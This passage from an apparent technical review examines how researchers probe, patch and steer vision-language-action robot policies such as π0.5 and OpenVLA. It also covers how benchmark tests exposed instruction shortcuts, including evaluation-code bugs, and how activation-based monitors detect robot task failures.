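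Patching can put the network in a state that ordinary inputs would never cause, so it doesn't show that the network normally produces its behaviour in the same way. Grant and colleagues found that, at layer 16 of π0.5's action expert, only 0.4 to 9.1 per cent of their injected activations fell within the range that covers 95 per cent of natural activations, depending on which tasks supplied the natural ones. They therefore also injected random vectors of the same size, which disturb the network at least as much but carry no information about task A.

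The depth of a patch also affects what we can conclude from it. After a patch in an early layer, the later layers still have to compute a movement from the current camera images, whereas a patch in the last layer copies a movement the policy has already computed.

### Why tools made for language models transfer badly

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* treats the seven properties that these tools depend on as convenient features of one type of network. It identifies which of these properties are missing in each of seven types of VLA.

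A language model has one unembedding matrix, the table of weights W that turns the final activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the vector h at an earlier layer ℓ,

scores = W hₗ,

and see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. They call this the logit lens. It is approximate even in a chatbot, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it assumes that the earlier vector already has the format the output layer expects. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that the result shows what information is present, not what the model uses. The action expert in π0.5 has no vocabulary at all, since it outputs changes to a noisy action chunk. Applied to the model's language backbone, the logit lens would still return words, whether or not they had anything to do with the movement.

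Another convenience is that a language model computes each output in a single pass. π0.5 needs ten steps from random noise, which complicates patching. In the earlier elbow example, the network changed the command by −1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2. If a researcher replays that change in a run whose noise happens to be 0.1, the command comes out as −0.9. In general, with a for the original movement and ε for the noise, injecting run A into run B gives

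final movement = a(A) + ε(B) − ε(A).

Grant and colleagues had this problem on a real arm, where the injected task had only weak control and the gripper commands were too large. Reusing the noise from run A fixed it. In two simulated tests with fresh noise, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, larger than the movement itself, which had a size of 1.03. They didn't correct for this in their main simulation results, but there they scored only the direction of the movement, not its size.

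Language models also have one residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. π0.5 has two streams of different widths, and GR00T N1.5 has three groups of layers. In SmolVLA, the code that runs the policy calls the parts of each layer directly, so a patch in the usual place changes nothing. Grant and colleagues had to patch one component of each layer instead, which left the rest of the stream intact. A researcher who overlooked this might report the lack of effect as a finding about the policy.

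A VLA that outputs its movements as tokens, like a language model, is not necessarily easier to study. Grant and colleagues trained autoencoders to reconstruct the original OpenVLA's activations, with an R² of 0.87 to 0.96, but replacing the activations with these reconstructions in any layer except the last reduced task success to zero. OpenVLA sorts each movement value into one of 256 bins, so a small reconstruction error can shift a value into the next bin, and the mistake then affects the tokens that follow.

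Tests also take a lot of computing time. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that researchers can only test a change to a VLA by letting the robot act, whereas they can read the effect of a change to a chatbot in its next words. Grant and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of data-centre graphics processor time.

### Replaying one task during another

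In the largest of these studies, Grant and colleagues tested whether a VLA responds to the objects in front of it or repeats a stored movement. They ran over 420,000 episodes on four simulated benchmarks with six models: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions. In the main experiment, they gave the model camera images of scene B and an instruction for task B, but injected activations from task A.

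They count the injection as successful if the direction of the robot's movement is closer to its direction in ordinary episodes of A than in ordinary episodes of B. The figures depend heavily on whether near-ties count.

| Model | Episodes | Completed task B | More like A, near-ties excluded | More like A, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
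| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column also uses a different measure (the velocity of the robot's hand) and fewer episodes. ACT is missing because the injection did not change its actions, so it provides no evidence either way.

The averages for SmolVLA and GR00T combine very different results. SmolVLA's 52.1 per cent combines a success rate of 78.6 per cent for injections into its action expert with 25.6 per cent for injections into its vision-language part. The π0.5 experiment used only the action expert, so 78.6 per cent is the fairer comparison. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, which interleaves the two parts, but the partial patch they had to use could also explain some of it. GR00T's rate was 85.6 per cent on LIBERO-Goal but 33.3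 per cent on the long tasks. Random vectors injected into π0.5 scored between 43 and 50 per cent, so an average in the fifties may be little better than chance.

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 has learned "coordinate-bound" movements, tied to fixed places in the robot's workspace. The 99.6 per cent result is weak evidence for that, because the design of the experiment almost guarantees it. The researchers overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 action positions, on every step. No later layer takes in the camera images, so the scene could barely affect what the robot did next. They report that with the same starting noise, the injected run reproduces A's action exactly. In effect, they played back a recording, which doesn't show that the policy ignores the positions of objects when nobody interferes.

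In additional tests, mixing A's activations equally with the live ones made the movement more like A's in 34 of 35 episodes, while a quarter-strength mix did so in only 4 of 35. When the researchers injected A's steps in shuffled order, 87 per cent of episodes still counted as A. This shows a weakness in the scoring, because a shuffled recording is not a sensible way to do any task. The hand's whole path was closer to A's in about 90 per cent of LIBERO-Goal episodes but only 46 per cent of episodes with long tasks.

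### The tests on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after training π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without injection, the policy succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They recorded the policy's activations while the arm stacked one block on another and while it put a soft toy in a bowl, then injected each recording when the policy was given the instruction for the other task.

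With the block-stacking activations injected, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction was about the toy. With the toy activations injected and an instruction to stack the blocks, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first but failed to grip it. In the control trials, with no injection or with random vectors, the arm did the task it had not been instructed to do once in 97 attempts.

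The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, on nothing or on whichever block was in that place. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. These tests show that injected activations can control a physical robot, and that the policy doesn't correct them when they no longer fit the scene. Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position, which counts against treating its ordinary behaviour as playback.

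Grant and colleagues got more revealing results by changing activations much earlier in the network, because the rest of the network still had the camera images and had to produce the movement itself. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, then added a single direction, computed from episodes with the real instruction, to the activations at layer 2 of π0.5's language backbone. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 139 with the real instruction. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part. The researchers did not test whether such an edit can override a conflicting instruction.

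### Taking the instruction away

An empty instruction is a simple way to check whether information that a probe finds in the activations matters to the robot. Grant and colleagues report these success rates with the correct instruction and with none:

| Model | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 55.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% |
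| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% | no result |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0.0% | no result | no result |

The drop is largest on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene is always the same and so doesn't show what the robot should do. The scene provides more clues on LIBERO-Object, and most of the models do better without instructions there than on LIBERO-Goal. The exception is SmolVLA, which failed all 500 episodes.

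These figures correct an earlier abstract of the same study, in which Grant and colleagues wrote that π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT did as well with empty instructions as with correct ones, and that language was "read but not used". The newer results support a narrower claim, that policies use the instruction mainly when the images alone don't determine the task.

A policy may use only part of an instruction's wording. When π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. Changing the object's name in the instruction made no statistically significant difference to where the robot's hand ended up, although one of the three comparisons had only 60 episodes.

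### Steering speed, height and the choice of object

Steering means changing activations to produce a particular behaviour. Häon and colleagues did it with single neurons and no autoencoder. They write the output of a transformer's feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes each position separately, as a sum over neurons:

output = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₙ(x)wₙ,

where fᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i and wᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. They use the unembedding matrix to find the words that each wᵢ makes most likely, and group neurons whose words suggest "fast", "slow" or "up". To steer the robot, they set fᵢ for a whole group to a constant α, whatever the input.

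This method relies on the policy outputting tokens, as language models do, so the study used two policies that do this, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. By the study's count, robot training had converted only less than a quarter of the neurons to predicting actions, and many of the others still had a recognisable theme from the original language training.

In simulation, activating "fast" neurons in OpenVLA moved the hand 27.73 per cent further per step, on average, than activating "slow" ones. The effect ranged from 148.54 per cent in the best setting to practically nothing in the weakest. Activating "up" neurons worked well in the later layers but hardly at all in the early layers alone.

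For tests on a UR5 arm, Häon and colleagues trained π0-FAST on 120 demonstrations of moving a toy seal at different speeds and 75 of lifting a toy penguin to different heights. The instructions never mentioned speed or height. They report that the "fast" neurons sped the task up and the "slow" ones slowed it down. Grant and colleagues say the method also changed the lift height. The policy had therefore linked words from its language training to unlabelled differences in motion. However, the robot was still doing the instructed task, at a different speed or height.

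Swann and colleagues steered with features from their autoencoders instead. If v is the direction of a feature, they replace each activation vector y with

y′ = y + αv.

With the feature for being above an object, π0.5 approached the object in three tasks and hovered over it without picking it up. With the feature for carrying, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Both results fit the names the researchers had given the features beforehand.

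Steering can also affect which object the robot chooses. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues used autoencoder features to do this on a physical robot running π0.5 with an empty instruction. Grant and colleagues also report that Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues got a similar result using linear readouts instead of an autoencoder, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

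These results come closer to changing the robot's goal than changing its speed does. With an empty instruction, though, the feature had no competing request to override. Grant and colleagues raise the more basic objection that each object tends to appear in the same places during training, so a feature that seems to represent the cup may instead represent the cup's usual location. If the cup is in its usual place, steering with the feature would send the arm to the same spot in either case. To tell which one the feature represents, researchers would have to move the cup and steer again.

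### Whether most features are memorised

Swann and colleagues concluded that the great majority of the features they extracted correspond to particular training demonstrations, not to skills that carry over between scenes. They labelled 15 features as general and 15 as memorised for each training dataset, and fitted a formula to sort the rest. For policies trained on LIBERO it is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r),

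where o is the average number of separate bursts of activity per episode, c is the share of episodes in which the feature is active, a is its average strength, r is how long it stays active relative to the episode, and σ converts the total into a probability. General features tend to come on briefly, in many episodes, when something happens such as a grasp. Memorised ones stay on through most of an episode and appear in only one or two scenes.

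| Policy and training data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

DROID is a much more varied dataset, with 1,545 tasks. People could interpret 95 of 120 features, which is compatible with the table because a feature can be easy to interpret and still belong to a single scene.

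Ahmed and colleagues reply that this conclusion depends on how Swann and colleagues fitted their autoencoder. Swann and colleagues averaged the vectors for all the image patches and words in a frame into one, arguing that a moment in time is the natural unit for robot data. Ahmed and colleagues fitted their autoencoder to each vector separately. They also listed concepts in advance, named features by a fixed rule, and kept a name only if it held on episodes not used to choose it. Many features' names still held from new starting positions and on an unseen task. They then forced single named features in OpenVLA to a high value while the robot was running. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in which the arm's movement matched the feature's name rose from 0–25 per cent to 92–100 per cent.

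Experiments by Grant and colleagues support part of the reply. When they replaced activations in π0.5's backbone with an averaged reconstruction, success fell to zero at every layer from 0 to 12. That range includes layers 5 and 11, from which Swann and colleagues sampled their π0.5 features. An averaged autoencoder evidently loses something essential at those layers, possibly including general features. That doesn't mean the features Swann and colleagues found are spurious, and two of them steered the robot as predicted.

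Swann and colleagues' formula is another reason for caution about the exact percentages. Other things being equal, each extra burst per episode multiplies the odds of a "general" label by more than six, so features that activate only once are less likely to get that label. They acknowledge that some features seem general but are active only at the start or end of an episode, and don't fit their two categories.

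The 97 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much of π0.5 is memorised. The comparison between datasets is more reliable, because Swann and colleagues used averaged autoencoders and fitted their formula in the same way for both. Ahmed and colleagues show that general features exist and affect movement, but they looked only for concepts on their list, so they don't provide a comparable percentage. A policy could easily contain both hundreds of general features and many memorised scenes.

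### How much opacity the methods remove

These methods help most with the way a network mixes information together when it stores it. Autoencoders turn many of the unreadable coordinates into features that people can name, and some of these names hold up in tests on new episodes and predict how the arm will move. But even the better autoencoder lowered π0.5's success rate by almost nine percentage points, so its reconstruction left out some of what the policy needs.

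Reading and changing activations is a weaker substitute for an interface. A probe can estimate a position in centimetres, but perhaps not precisely. When Grant and colleagues used a probe to predict the state from π0.5's action expert, its R² was 0.45. If the positions of bowls on a table typically varied by 10 cm, a probe that good would usually be wrong by about 7 cm, too much to detect a 4 cm error. A pipeline's log contains the value that determined the grasp, but a probe's estimate may not match what the policy used. Checking this requires changing the activations and seeing whether the grasp moves to match.

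These methods partly explain why the arm made a particular movement. They can show that a feature for carrying was active too early, or that an early layer had selected the wrong task. So far they are much better at distinguishing stages and goals than at explaining why a grasp missed by a few centimetres.

These methods help least with behaviour that unfolds over many steps. Researchers can log named features throughout an episode and see when one changed. To test whether that change caused a failure, they have to rerun the episode from the same starting noise with every object back in its original position, which is practical in a simulator but rarely in a real kitchen.

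## When a policy succeeds without following the instruction

A robot can complete the right task without using the instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT did on LIBERO-Object when Grant and colleagues left the instruction empty. The policy's normal success rate doesn't show this, and the policy doesn't log the name of the object it is moving toward.

The usual explanation is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't what the instruction refers to. For example, *RHO* (2026) reports that each named item in LIBERO-Object has a fixed position on the table during training. When the instruction is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", grasping whatever is in the soup's position works as well during training as finding the soup, and a network may learn it more easily.

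### Why LIBERO allows shortcuts

Developers usually test policies on the same LIBERO tasks they used for training. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the starting positions change, by amounts a person can hardly see, so any cue that worked in training also works in the test.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) expresses the problem as conditional entropy, H(T | x), the uncertainty about the task T that remains once the cue x is known. With ten equally likely tasks and no cue, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The instruction reduces it to about zero, as it should. In three of the four LIBERO sets, the scene alone also reduces it to about zero, because each task has its own layout. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so the scene alone leaves the full 3.3 bits.

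An experiment in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows how often a policy can complete the right task from the scene alone. The researchers replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0, with the paper's own guidance method added, still succeeded in 96.2 per cent of LIBERO-Object episodes, 79.0 per cent of LIBERO-Spatial and 69.4 per cent of LIBERO-Long, but only 5.4 per cent of LIBERO-Goal.

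The instruction can become a shortcut too, if each sentence in the training data always goes with much the same movement. A policy can then treat the sentence as a key that retrieves the movement, without working out where the named object is. Chen and colleagues show that flow matching doesn't rule this out. Because training penalises squared error, the best possible prediction is an average,

v* = E[x₁ − x₀ | xₜ, t, s, ℓ],

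where x₁ is the demonstrated movement, x₀ the noise, xₜ their mixture, s the scene and ℓ the instruction. If the instruction nearly determines the demonstrated movement, then

E[x₁ − x₀ | xₜ, t, s, ℓ] ≈ E[x₁ − x₀ | xₜ, t, k(ℓ)],

where k(ℓ) is the familiar task that best matches the instruction. A network that uses only k(ℓ) to choose its movement then has almost the same training error as one that finds the object.

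More demonstrations of the same kind don't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues increased π0.5's training data from a quarter of the LIBERO demonstrations to all of them, its success rate with rearranged objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below normal in every set.

### Moving the objects and changing the goal

To detect a shortcut, researchers use perturbation tests, which change one thing and measure the drop in success. LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built for this purpose, makes five kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks:

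- the colour, texture or size of the objects
- their starting positions
- the wording of the instruction, with the same meaning
- the task itself, for example a bowl in place of a bottle, using only objects and actions from the training data
- the surroundings, such as a different workspace.

Zhou and colleagues ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task. All three normally succeed in 82 to 99 per cent of episodes, depending on the task set. With the objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 fell to about zero on every set, and π0.5 fell to between 8 and 38 per cent. With a new task, no model scored above 1 per cent on any set. But rewording the instruction barely changed the scores, which stayed between 82 and 98 per cent.

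π0.5 averages 38 per cent on LIBERO-Goal when objects are moved, but it succeeds 88 to 98 per cent of the time on four tasks and never on the other six. One of the six is "Put the bowl on the plate", where its success rate fell from 90 per cent to zero. The old movement probably still worked in some of the new layouts but not in others.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models recall movements by rote. In one demonstration, they put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing normally stood, and the robot picked up the soup, although the instruction still named the dressing. In another, they replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the robot put the salad dressing in the basket as usual.

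### The wrong instruction in the released code

Two of the five LIBERO-PRO tests had a serious error. Chen and colleagues explain that the benchmark stores each changed instruction inside a task file, but the released evaluation code reads the instruction from the file's name, which still has the old wording. The policy therefore received the old instruction, while the simulator scored it on the new goal. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the error.

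For the rewording test, this means that the policy never saw the new wording, so the test repeated the original one. In the new-task test, the policy might receive "put the bowl on the plate" while the simulator checks whether the bowl is on the stove, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would score zero. The published results fit this explanation, since the rewording scores are almost identical to the originals and the new-task scores are almost exactly zero. *RoboThink* (2026) deliberately creates a similar mismatch in a test called "misheard requests", in which the policy gets the instruction for another task in the same scene while a separate agent has the true one.

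Chen and colleagues corrected the code and tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The table gives success rates as percentages, each from 500 episodes, with π0.5 first and GR00T second.

| Set | Unchanged | Reworded | New object appearance | Positions swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.4 / 93.6 | 98.0 / 88.8 | 98.0 / 93.0 | 46.6 / 1.2 | 53.0 / 51.4 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.6 / 95.6 | 99.0 / 97.6 | 94.4 / 86.0 | 18.2 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 9.0 |
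| LIBERO-Goal | 96.4 / 94.2 | 94.6 / 93.8 | 88.8 / 76.0 | 34.2 / 2.2 | 21.2 / 10.0 |
| LIBERO-Long | 91.8 / 89.0 | 90.8 / 88.4 | 66.8 / 54.6 | 9.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 10.2 |

The finding that performance collapses when objects are moved still holds, because the error did not affect that test. The two studies roughly agree on this result for π0.5, except on LIBERO-Spatial, where Zhou and colleagues reported 20 per cent. The finding that performance is stable when instructions are reworded also holds, but only because of the new measurements. Scores on new tasks, originally reported as near zero, range from 9 to 53 per cent after correction. That is still a large drop, but the policies may be responding somewhat to the new instruction.

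The policies also fail tasks that are clearly possible. To check that the tasks could be done, Chen and colleagues wrote a script that reads the target's name from the instruction, takes the object's true position from the simulator and moves the object to the basket. The script completed 90 of 100 new tasks on LIBERO-Object, where π0.5 completed 11 per cent.

### What the robot does instead

A robot with a low success rate might look for the right object and fumble the grasp, or it might do the old task perfectly. To find out which, Chen and colleagues changed the scene or the instruction in 381 π0.5 episodes and had an annotator label what the arm did. The robot did the original task in 52 per cent of episodes and a different task from the training data in 15 per cent. It followed the change at least approximately in 27 per cent, and showed no recognisable plan in only 4 per cent. A second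 annotator labelled 117 of the episodes and agreed fairly well with the first on which ones repeated familiar behaviour (κ = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GR00T's results were similar, although it followed the change in only 14 per cent of episodes.

The 15 per cent counts against the idea that π0.5 ignores language. If the words had no effect, changing them in an unchanged scene would not make the robot switch to another task. On LIBERO-Goal, when the researchers changed several parts of the instruction at once, the robot switched to some other familiar task in 21 of 30 episodes, so the instruction affected its choice of movement but led to the wrong one.

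π0.5 also uses its cameras. When Chen and colleagues moved the target 10 cm on LIBERO-Object, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 episodes. They then put a different object in the target's usual slot and shifted that object by 10 cm. In all nine trials the arm tracked the wrong object to its new position and picked it up. This isn't the blind playback that Grant and colleagues produced by injecting activations. The policy chose its target by the usual location, and then used vision to reach whatever was there.

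If a lack of variety in the training data causes the problem, varied data should reduce it. Chen and colleagues tested this on a UR5e arm with 400 demonstrations per policy. A policy trained on a single layout succeeded in all 40 trials with familiar positions but only 3 of 40 with new ones. They trained a second policy on four layouts that required different reaches for the same instruction, and paired the contrasting demonstrations in each training update. This policy succeeded in 35 of 40 trials with new positions.

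The improvement was limited to what the new data varied. In LIBERO-Spatial, the target is always a bowl. Similar training with rearranged scenes made π0.5 much better at new destinations, but it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object.

### Why stability under rewording proves little

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, which vary the object layout, camera viewpoint, starting pose of the arm, wording, lighting, background and image noise. Changing the camera viewpoint or starting pose lowered success rates the most, in some models from about 95 per cent to below 30. Rewording caused the second-smallest average drop, even though some rewrites were drastic, such as calling a plate "the flat surface used for holding food".

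Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for this stability. The policy might understand the sentence, match a few keywords, or hardly use language at all. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its score on LIBERO-Object remained largely unchanged, which favours the third explanation for that set. When they changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and in the cases they show, the robot still picked up the original item.

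In any rewording test, the correct movement stays the same, so a policy that uses the instruction and one that ignores it should both pass. A new goal in the same scene separates them, because only the policy that uses the instruction can succeed. On the real arm, Chen and colleagues' single-layout policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with paraphrased instructions, but in only 4 of 20 when the objects had swapped places.

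Rewording tests are more informative on LIBERO-Goal, because a policy that ignored the words could not tell which of the ten tasks to do, and would average about 10 per cent if it always did the same one. π0.5 scored 94.6 per cent in the corrected LIBERO-PRO test, which shows that it connected the paraphrases to the right tasks, though it could have done so by retrieving the nearest familiar instruction. With Fei and colleagues' rewrites, OpenVLA-OFT scored 53.2 per cent on LIBERO-Goal, compared with 99.0 per cent on LIBERO-Object. Their general claim that models tend to completely ignore instructions is therefore too strong. They also report that blank instructions seriously hurt OpenVLA-OFT only on LIBERO-Long, whereas Grant and colleagues found a steep drop on LIBERO-Goal.

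Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *La-JEPA*, found that the released LIBERO-Plus evaluator also has a code error. It adds each perturbation's settings to most of the instructions, so a test of lighting, for instance, also changes the text. Fixing this raised the overall score of Fast-WAM, a world-action model, from 51.5 to 70.8 per cent. StarVLA, which builds on a vision-language model, rose only from 76.7 to 77.6, and NowWAM, another world-action model, stayed at 86.2. Like a good score on reworded instructions, these small changes are ambiguous, because a policy unaffected by stray text may be picking out the relevant words or ignoring the instruction altogether.

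### Corrupting the instruction in five ways

Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the influence of language inside the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They sampled 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of the LIBERO-Long tasks and corrupted the instruction in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general term, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
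- naming an object that appears in no LIBERO scene
- deleting the whole instruction.

They left the images unchanged, and measured how each layer's response to the corruption affected the error between the predicted movement and the recorded one. Patching every layer separately would have taken too much computing time, so they mostly used attribution patching, which estimates the result from a slope:

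effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt) · g,

where the two a's are a layer's activations with the original and the corrupted instruction, and g is the rate at which the error changes as those activations change. They then checked some layers with ordinary activation patching.

Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to an empty instruction, but weakly to synonyms and general terms. They also barely reacted when the instruction named an absent object, although Wulff and Cangelosi had expected a large effect because this made the task impossible. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. This fits what Chen and colleagues saw in LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot picked up the bowl whatever object the instruction named.

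The measurements are more reliable for GR00T than for π0.5. The correlation between attribution estimates and activation patching results was 0.946 for GR00T and 0.089 for π0.5. With reversed directions, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign for π0.5. Activation patching confirms that the words had a substantial effect on π0.5, but the layer-by-layer estimates deserve little trust.

Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that they compared every prediction with the original demonstration. Suppose the demonstration shows a mug going to the left plate, but the corrupted instruction has "right" in place of "left". A policy that interpreted the new instruction correctly would move right, away from the demonstration. A policy that misinterpreted it might also move away, and the error would be larger in both cases. The study therefore shows that language influences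 the action, but not that either model interprets the language correctly. The researchers also ran no full episodes, so they don't know where the arm would have ended up.

### Whether a modular system would have exposed the shortcut sooner

A modular pipeline would probably make this failure easier to spot, because it normally needs the name of a target before it can look for one. If the instruction is blank, the pipeline has nothing to pass to the detector, and an engineer would probably notice on the first run. If the instruction says "tomato sauce" and the arm goes to the soup, the engineer can see from the log whether the language module produced the wrong name or the detector attached the right name to the wrong can. Chen and colleagues' script has this kind of structure. It takes its target from the instruction, so it can't fall back on the usual slot. However, the script was given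 true object positions, so its 90 per cent score isn't fairly comparable with π0.5's.

One objection is that the detector could learn the same shortcut. If engineers trained it on LIBERO images, it might label whatever is in a certain slot as the soup. The log would then list "alphabet soup" with accurate coordinates in every standard episode, and nobody would have a reason to doubt it. Readable steps also don't guarantee success when the objects move. The programs in *RHO* solved only 12.2 per cent of the LIBERO-PRO episodes in which a distractor takes the target's slot.

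Readable code also helps only if people read it. The error in LIBERO-PRO was in ordinary public code and still got into the release. A pipeline's log wouldn't reveal a faulty success test either. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed episodes from OpenRUA, a system in which a language model writes robot programs. About a quarter of those failures involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

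The second argument is stronger when it comes to noticing the problem. Researchers discovered these shortcuts by moving objects and changing instructions, without needing access to a policy's internals. They would have needed the same tests for a pipeline with a badly trained detector. The main exception is the blank instruction, because a pipeline would probably have failed visibly where OpenVLA-OFT carried on.

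The first argument is stronger when the goal is to find the cause of a failure. With a pipeline, an engineer could compare the logged name and position with the real scene after a single failure. For π0.5, Chen and colleagues needed hundreds of labelled videos. They also studied 45 episodes in which the robot did a familiar task other than the one instructed, comparing the activations that the action expert reads with those that each of the ten training instructions produced in the same scene. The closest match was the instruction for the task the robot did in 34 of the 45 episodes, while comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22.

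## Finding out why a robot failed

When a robot fails at a task, its engineers want to detect the failure, preferably while the robot is still moving, find which part or step of the system caused it (fault attribution), and repair the system so that it doesn't happen again. Opacity hinders detection much less than the other two, because a monitor can detect failures almost perfectly from activations that nobody understands. Attribution is much harder, and repair usually depends on it. Modular systems are easier to diagnose and repair, but their advantage is smaller than the opacity of end-to-end policies suggests.

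### Detecting a failure

The simplest alarm needs no access to the policy and goes off once an attempt has lasted longer than 95 per cent of successful ones. Ahmed and colleagues tried this rule on OpenVLA and π0.5 in LIBERO, and it typically went off 49 to 158 steps after the attempt had gone wrong, depending on the tasks. Their monitor, MIND, uses the policy's activations and typically went off 10 to 28 steps after things had gone wrong.

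MIND starts from features that a sparse autoencoder has extracted and a fixed rule has named, such as "gripper about to close". For each feature it keeps five numbers at every step. One records whether the feature is on. Three are averages of that value over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, which show how long the feature has been on. The last is how often the feature has recently switched on or off. An arm that hovers over the table, repeatedly starting to descend and stopping again, has a high switching rate for "moving down". MIND puts all these numbers into one vector z and computes a score,

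s = w·z + w₀,

where training chooses the weights w and the offset w₀ so that failing frames score high and successful ones low. This is the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe.

Training also requires marking when each failure began. Ahmed and colleagues use the last time the robot dropped the object, or the step by which 90 per cent of successful episodes had reached a stage that the failed episode never reached, whichever comes first. They leave out the frames before that point, because the policy may still have been doing everything right. They set the alarm threshold so that about 5 per cent of successful training episodes would set off the alarm, and the score has to stay above the threshold for three frames in a row.

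π0.5 rarely fails the standard LIBERO tasks, so the researchers moved the objects by up to 13 cm and turned them by up to 45 degrees, which made 30 per cent of attempts fail. They then tested the monitor on 77 failures and 88 successes that it had not been trained on. Its AUROC was 0.991. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A comparison monitor that used the raw activations, without any named features, reached 0.988, a difference well within the margin of error.

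At the chosen thresholds, MIND caught 99 per cent of the failures and the comparison monitor caught 95 per cent. MIND's median delay was 10 steps, compared with 25 for the other monitor. MIND also raised false alarms in three of the 88 successes (3 per cent), compared with five (6 per cent), a difference of only two episodes. The near-tie in AUROC is more relevant to opacity. The comparison monitor detects failures almost perfectly even though none of its inputs has a name, so people can detect that a policy is failing without understanding the policy.

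Detection was much weaker on a physical arm running π0.5. MIND's AUROC was 0.70 on a task that involved putting a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 0.60 on stacking cups. The raw activations did about as well, and none of these results was clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings. The operator stopped a failing arm about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14 per cent of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with about 65 per cent for OpenVLA in simulation. To check whether the small number of attempts could be responsible, they cut the OpenVLA data to the same size, and the median AUROC stayed at 0.86 or higher. The best of several variants detected 8 of the 11 stove failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts.

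### Why a good alarm can give a poor diagnosis

Because MIND's score is a weighted sum, it splits exactly into a contribution from each number. If z̄ is the average of z over successful frames and s̄ is its score, then

s − s̄ = w₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + w₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + …

Adding up the terms that belong to each named concept gives a ranking of what set off the alarm. In one failed attempt by OpenVLA to put a black bowl on a plate, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. About 32 per cent of the evidence was the silence of features that are normally always on, 30 per cent was the decision to close the gripper, and 13 per cent was a forward movement. No feature for a grasped bowl ever came on. A language model then turned this record into a short note, which said that the policy had decided to close the gripper five times. (The exact split applies only to the weighted-sum version. The 0.991 for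 π0.5 came from a version based on decision trees.)

Ahmed and colleagues compared the type of failure named in each note with the type recorded by the simulator. For OpenVLA, the notes were correct for 2 of 19 failures on LIBERO-Spatial, 9 of 14 on LIBERO-Object and 4 of 15 on LIBERO-Goal. The alarm's AUROC was 1.00 on LIBERO-Spatial, where the notes were least accurate. For π0.5, the notes were correct for about a third of failures.

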